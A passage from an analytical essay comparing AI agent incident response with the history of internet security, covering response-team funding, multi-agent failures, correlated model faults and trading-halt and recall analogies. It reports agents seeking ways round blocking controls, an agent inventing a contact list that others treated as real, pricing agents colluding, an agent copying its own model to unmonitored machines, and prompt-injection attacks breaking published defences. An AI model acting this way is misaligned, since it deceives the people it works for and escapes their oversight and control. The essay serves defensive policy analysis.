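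Developers are the obvious source of money for a response team, since their models create much of the work. But a team that relied on their donations might hesitate to blame a donor or to tell victims something the donor wants kept quiet. A funding rule like the one in SB 315 could avoid this problem. The engrossed bill requires large developers to pay the state agency a share of the cost of administering the Act, so a developer can't cut off the money because it dislikes a finding. A response team could be funded the same way, with its budget fixed for several years and the paying companies given no role in choosing its director. The legislature could still abolish the fee, and the CVE scare showed how quickly a shared service can be at risk when it depends on a single government.

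## Where does the comparison with the internet fail?

Response teams, lists of known flaws and automatic updates made the internet safe enough for banking and shopping, although they never got rid of crime. OpenAI and others hope that similar institutions can do the same for agents. When NIST asked for comments on agent security, most respondents seemed to share part of this hope. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting.

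How much the internet's principles need adapting for agents depends on how agents differ from the computers and programs those principles were meant for. Some of the differences are smaller than they look, because the internet has had similar problems.

### Harm without an attacker

Internet security mostly assumes that somebody is trying to break in. An agent can do harm with a valid credential and no intruder, as agents did in some of the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Eurasia Review gives the example of a research agent that may inspect a project's code but may not contact its maintainer. If the agent also has an email account for other work, the email service will deliver its message to the maintainer, because the service checks who is sending the message but doesn't check whether the agent's task allows it.

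Punishment also works differently. Robert Morris received three years' probation and a fine of $10,050 for releasing his worm, and the threat of prosecution has presumably deterred others. Reid and colleagues point out that neither dismissal nor legal liability can deter an agent. The law can still put pressure on the developer and the deployer, who may not have known what the agent would do.

Software caused accidents without any attacker long before language models. In August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers and missed the last one. Old code on that server began sending unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The usual protections, such as spending caps and a quick way to stop the program, work whatever the cause of the accident, so they would also limit the damage from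 an agent.

Unlike Knight's old code, a capable agent may look for a way around a control that blocks its goal. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the October 2026 guidance includes, among its examples of control incidents, an agent that exploits a weakness introduced by human error. So a deployer has to plan for accidents in which an agent may try to get past controls as persistently as an attacker would.

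Many responders still think mainly about attacks. In an abstract published by NIST (2026), Saul of Amazon Web Services says every phase of incident response needs rethinking when "the asset under attack" is a model or an agent. This is good advice for attacks like the thief's email, but it leaves out incidents that an agent causes without being attacked.

### Behaviour that a developer cannot simply patch

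The Morris worm exploited a flaw in the finger service that programmers could fix by making the program check the length of incoming text. If a language model accepts false invoices, there is no equivalent line of code to fix, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. The developer can train the model further, give it new instructions or filter what it reads, but none of these guarantees that the behaviour is gone, and more training may also change other behaviour.

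The comparison with the internet fails most clearly on prompt injection. Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form on a website. If the website pastes that text into its own command, the database may carry out both. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model receives its instructions and an attacker's email as one stream of text and has no strict way to keep them apart. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

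Experiments support this pessimism. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, they broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although many had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Real attackers may have less time and skill than these researchers, but a thief who can send the same email to thousands of companies needs it to work only occasionally.

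Injected instructions can also spread when a compromised agent passes them to another agent in a message or summary. Reid and colleagues cite a study that counted 506 injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for agents. The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed.

Cybersecurity has never found a complete fix for fraudulent emails to people either. Companies limit what one deceived employee can do, and they can limit an agent the same way. In one design described by Reid and colleagues, the model writes a short program for the task before it sees any private data. Separate software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks transfers to unauthorised destinations. In another design, the agent handles only placeholders such as "customer's date of birth", and ordinary software fills in the real details after checking that the recipient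 is allowed to have them.

These designs protect the company even if the model treats the email as genuine, but they work best for tasks with predictable steps. An agent that can do only what its designers foresaw is much less useful, and many companies will be tempted to remove the limits.

### Failures that are hard to reproduce

To fix ordinary software, a programmer usually tries to reproduce the failure. This is harder with an agent because, as ExecutiveGov notes, its output may differ under similar conditions.

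Suppose the purchasing agent misreads one order in 200. An investigator would have to repeat the task about 600 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. This is practical if each run takes a minute and costs a few cents, but not if it takes a day or involves other companies' agents. Those agents will also have changed since the incident.

Ordinary programs can also fail intermittently. For example, whether copies of the Morris worm detected each other depended partly on timing and on how busy the machine was. Investigators study such bugs with detailed records and many repeated tests, and both methods work for agents. But a programmer who fixes a bug can often explain why it won't return, while someone who retrains a model may know only that the mistake has become rarer.

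### Actions that outpace people

PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop expected some agent failures to unfold faster than people can react.

Putting a person in charge of approvals doesn't necessarily solve this. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers who face a rapid stream of requests come to trust the system too much, approve by reflex and eventually lose the skill to judge the work. Months can pass before anyone notices that such a review has stopped catching mistakes. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known errors into the stream and counting how many the reviewers catch. Jenkins and colleagues add that a reviewer needs enough information to understand what is happening, and the authority and practical means to intervene.

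The internet has also had emergencies that moved too fast for people to organise a response. In January 2003, the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Network operators contained it afterwards by blocking the port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that it used. Machines that already had Microsoft's six-month-old patch were safe throughout.

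Protections against agent failures can also be put in place beforehand, such as a bank's automatic hold on payments to new accounts. But the Slammer worm could be blocked with one rule because it sent the same small packet every time. Two agents pursuing the same forbidden goal may use different tools and words, so it is harder to write a rule that stops them both without stopping legitimate work.

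### Models that change every few months

Windows XP remained in use for more than a decade, which gave security researchers time to learn its weaknesses. But a company may replace the model behind its AI agent several times a year. The new model may resist a thief's email that fooled the old one but fall for a different email, and the company's earlier tests are little help in predicting which emails will work.

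This makes it difficult to approve an agent at all. Reid and colleagues write that risk assessors normally expect a list of everything a system will do, and that many agents never get past the experimental stage because nobody can supply one. They raise the idea of treating an agent more like an apprentice, who earns wider responsibilities as evidence of good work builds up. If the furniture maker gave its agent a $500 limit in January and raised it to $5,000 in June, the good record would belong to the January model. If a new model replaced it in July, the limit should arguably go back to $500, although few companies will want to do that.

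Standard tests can make a change of model less risky. The furniture maker could keep a collection of difficult emails and past mistakes, and test every new model on it before giving the model access to money. Programmers have long tested new versions of software this way. Such tests catch old failures that return, but a model's new abilities can cause kinds of failure that the collection doesn't include.

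Bucknall and colleagues point to a broader difference in pace and purpose. Internet protocols came out of decades of publicly funded research, and their first users were mostly academics. Private companies developed agent protocols in months and may see them as commercial products. Internet security was already late when businesses arrived, but businesses have used agent protocols from the start.

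### Harmless agents that fail together

A group of agents can fail even if each one passes its own tests. Reid and colleagues' August 2026 framework is the most detailed attempt so far to list such failures and match them with controls.

A mishap in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, shows how easily one agent's mistake can spread to others. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with a suitable name. The others took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days searching for it, while people repeatedly told them there was no list. The agents came from several companies, so using different models did not prevent the mistake from spreading.

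The table gives some of the framework's main failures.

| Failure | What happens | Possible controls | Who can apply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading error | One agent accepts another's mistake and builds on it | Fixed forms for handoffs; a check of the final result against the original request | Deployer |
| False consensus | Agents agree on a wrong answer because they share a model or defer to each other | Different models; votes in which agents cannot see each other's answers | Deployer |
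| Miscommunication between companies | Two agents give different meanings to a word such as "deadline" | Agreed definitions; confirmation of terms before a deal | Companies together |
| Overuse of a shared resource | Each agent takes a reasonable amount, but together they use it up | Quotas or prices | Shared platform |
| Collusion | Pricing agents learn that prices stay higher if none of them undercuts the rest | Monitoring of all sellers; suspension | Shared platform |
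| Destabilising reactions | Many agents respond to the same signal at once | Delays; automatic pauses | Shared platform |
| False identities | One agent poses as many | Identity systems that others can check | Builders of public infrastructure |

The deployer can apply only the first two rows of controls on its own. The others require companies to cooperate or a platform to impose rules, and there may be no platform on the open internet. Reid and colleagues offer the controls as options and do not claim that the list is complete.

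Suppose thousands of people let agents choose their electricity supplier. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and all the agents switch to it within minutes. The surge in demand leads it to raise its price, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest supplier, which then raises its price too. Each agent is doing what its user wants. A delay between deciding to switch and switching would dampen the cycle, because suppliers could see the surge coming.

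The evidence for these failures is uneven. Reid and colleagues cite one study that attributes about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents. Much of the evidence on bargaining, overuse and collusion comes from simulations. The best real-world example of collusion is from German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models, and the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used them. Reid and colleagues also say nobody has yet seen agents reshape their own shared infrastructure at scale.

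Computers that worked correctly have brought down a network before. In October 1986, the data rate between two sites in Berkeley a few hundred metres apart fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Each computer resent missing packets, which was sensible individually but made the congestion worse. Van Jacobson, a researcher at one of the sites, worked out how a sender could detect congestion and slow down, and this method became part of TCP. Common rules can therefore fix a collective failure without anyone controlling every machine.

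The internet's fix was easier to spread because everyone wanted the network to work. A seller makes more money when its agent colludes to keep prices high, so it would have little reason to adopt a rule against collusion. Reid and colleagues therefore say a shared agreement would have to make controls on collusion compulsory.

### 1,000 firms and one model

Agents that rely on the same model can also fail at the same time without interacting. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious agent failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten firms fail each day. If all 1,000 firms instead rely on one model with a 1% daily chance of a fault that affects every user, the average is still ten a day, but on 99 days out of 100 nothing happens, and on the remaining day all 1,000 firms fail.

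The table adds two cases in between and assumes that a response team can help 50 firms a day.

| Arrangement | Average failures per day | Days with any failure | Failures on a typical bad day | Time to help everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent firms | 10 | Nearly all | About 10 | Same day |
| 10 models with 100 firms each | 10 | About 10% | 100 | 2 days |
| 2 models with 500 firms each | 10 | About 2% | 500 | 10 days |
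| 1 model with 1,000 firms | 10 | 1% | 1,000 | 20 days |

Spreading firms across more models makes bad days more common but much smaller, so a team of ordinary size can cope with them. But a firm has little reason to choose a less popular model to help achieve this, because its own risk is 1% a day in every row of the table. It may also have no way of knowing which model its suppliers use.

In real cases, a fault may appear only in certain tasks, so some firms would escape it. But different models are not fully independent, because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance. On a question with four options, for example, two models that pick wrong answers at random will match a third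 of the time.

With conventional software, a single fault can already disrupt many organizations at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Agents could make this problem worse, particularly if a few models come to do work that many separate employees do now.

### Correcting or stopping many agents at once

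Dependence on a few providers also has an advantage. Most leading models run on their provider's own computers, so the provider can change or withdraw a model for every customer without asking them to install anything.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The usual tests had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday night, it had changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. By comparison, more than two months after Microsoft released the patch against Conficker, nearly a third of Windows computers still lacked it. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in 78 minutes, but people then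 had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand.

The same case shows how one mistake can reach a very large number of people over a weekend. Restoring the old model did not undo what people had already done on the faulty model's advice. If a faulty model had been paying invoices, restoring the old one would not have reversed the payments.

A provider has limited control even over its own models. Business customers can often stay on a particular version so that their agents don't change unexpectedly, and a correction to the latest version won't reach them. The provider could withdraw the old version, but this might stop a hospital's scheduling along with the furniture maker's purchasing. The provider must also notice the problem and be willing to act on it, which is harder when its own agents are the cause.

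Nobody can update every copy of an open model. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can copy them and run them on their own machines, and the developer has no list of who has done so. It can publish a safer version, but careless operators may not install it, and criminals will ignore it. The internet's slower methods of warning people, blocking harmful traffic and refusing suspect credentials still apply to these copies.

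### Trading halts and product recalls

People in finance and manufacturing have more experience than internet operators with stopping or correcting many things at once. US stock exchanges introduced automatic halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%.

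In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, automated trading contributed to a fall that temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off US share prices. Market-wide trading halts were not triggered because the fall did not reach the threshold then in force. Prices began to recover just after a five-second pause on one futures exchange, which suggests that even a very short interruption can break a feedback loop. The stock exchanges later cancelled trades at the most extreme prices, and regulators introduced halts for individual shares.

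Badly designed halts can add to a panic. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt in stock trading after a 5% fall and a full closure after a 7% fall. The rules closed the market on two of their first four days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before they were locked in, and the regulator suspended the rules. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the triggers for halting agents secret so that the agents can't exploit them. Secrecy might prevent a similar rush, but would also make it harder for honest companies to prepare for a halt or check that the rules are fair.

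A platform on which agents trade could halt trading as a stock exchange does, since it can monitor every transaction and pause all the agents. Agents on the open internet have no common exchange, so Reid and colleagues rely instead on limits that each deployer sets for its own agents, such as a maximum number of actions per minute. A threshold is also easier to choose for a share index than for a mixture of emails, purchases and file changes.

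In a product recall, by contrast, the faulty items are already scattered among their owners. A carmaker can trace its cars by their identification numbers and must repair safety defects for free, but the owners still have to bring the cars in. The recall of Takata's airbags, which could explode and throw metal fragments at people, covered about 67 million airbags in the US. Years after the recall began, millions had not been replaced.

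Software makes repairs faster but doesn't guarantee that they work. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and sent the fix as an over-the-air software update. The US road safety regulator opened an investigation into the update four months later, after crashes involving cars that had received it.

Driverless taxis are probably the closest precedent. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Three weeks later, California suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars across the country and recalled the software in all 950 cars. These measures worked because Cruise ran every car itself and needed a permit to operate. A provider of hosted agents has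 the same technical control, but in most industries it has no permit for a regulator to suspend. The publisher of an open model is in a weaker position than Takata because it can't write to the people who have copies.

### Is there time to learn from accidents?

The remaining disagreement is whether society can tolerate the harm from agents' failures while it learns from them. FAI argues that it can, as long as early accidents do little damage and are easy to understand. Perrow considered abandoning accident-prone technologies. FAI replies that society may reasonably prefer an occasional accident to rebuilding a technology from scratch, and that failures produce knowledge and prompt people to act.

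The July attack did produce some of this learning. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Four AI Agent Incidents Inspire Action Plan to Prepare for Autonomous Attacks* says that Hugging Face briefed 650 heads of corporate security, whose insights went into the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem. That audience was far larger than the one at the first meeting about the Morris worm, but its size doesn't show how many of the 650 companies changed anything.

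The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, because people, companies and laws adapt slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This would leave time to notice problems and respond. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because everyone would depend on those few. They also argue that a model often lacks the context to tell a harmful request from a harmless one, so many defences must be elsewhere, such as in email filters.

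Slow adoption protects less against agents than against most technologies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, so caution by customers would have made no difference. Consumers can also adopt an agent without the approval that a company would require. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies better to the furniture maker, which can decide how quickly to trust its agent with money.

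The opposing case is that institutions are too slow and should get more time, or that developers should prevent the worst failures before going further. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, asked developers in an open letter to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and develop shared safety rules in the meantime. The leading developers did not stop. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that AI is advancing far faster than political institutions can act. He notes that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

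Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the other two need competitors and governments to agree. Amodei is unusually well placed to judge how fast the technology is moving, but a coordinated slowdown could also help a leading company keep its position.

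The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. FAI accepts that there is less time than there was with the early internet, and says people should minimise the fallout from potentially catastrophic failures, including at AI companies. Outside evaluators, meanwhile, would help people learn from accidents as well as prevent them. The two sides disagree mainly about whether early failures will be small, visible and reversible.

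Most known failures have been fairly small, but the example of the 1,000 firms shows why a record without large failures can be misleading. If all the firms rely on one model, there is more than a one-in-three chance that 100 days will pass without a failure, even though the next one will hit every firm. If their failures were independent, people would expect to see some every day, so a record without any would be much more reassuring.

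It is more doubtful that accidents will be visible. PocketOS's customers noticed their missing bookings within a day, but Anthropic's invented police tip went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar. Microplastics, which FAI's own essay uses as an example of a modern risk, spread for decades before scientists began to understand their possible effects on people. The essay also concedes that malicious operators won't disclose their methods, so the most informative accidents may come from the companies that are already the most open.

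Whether a failure can be reversed depends on what the agent did. Railway recovered PocketOS's database, but nobody can recall copied emails or a model's weights once they have spread. Reid and colleagues add that once an action reaches another company, reversing it requires cooperation, a contract or a court, all of which work at human speed.

The case for learning from accidents is strongest for an agent like the furniture maker's. If its spending cap were low, its mistakes would be small, the supplier would notice an unpaid invoice, and the firm could bear the loss. An agent that copied its own model to machines nobody monitors would meet none of these three conditions. A response team could study the incident but might be unable to stop it.
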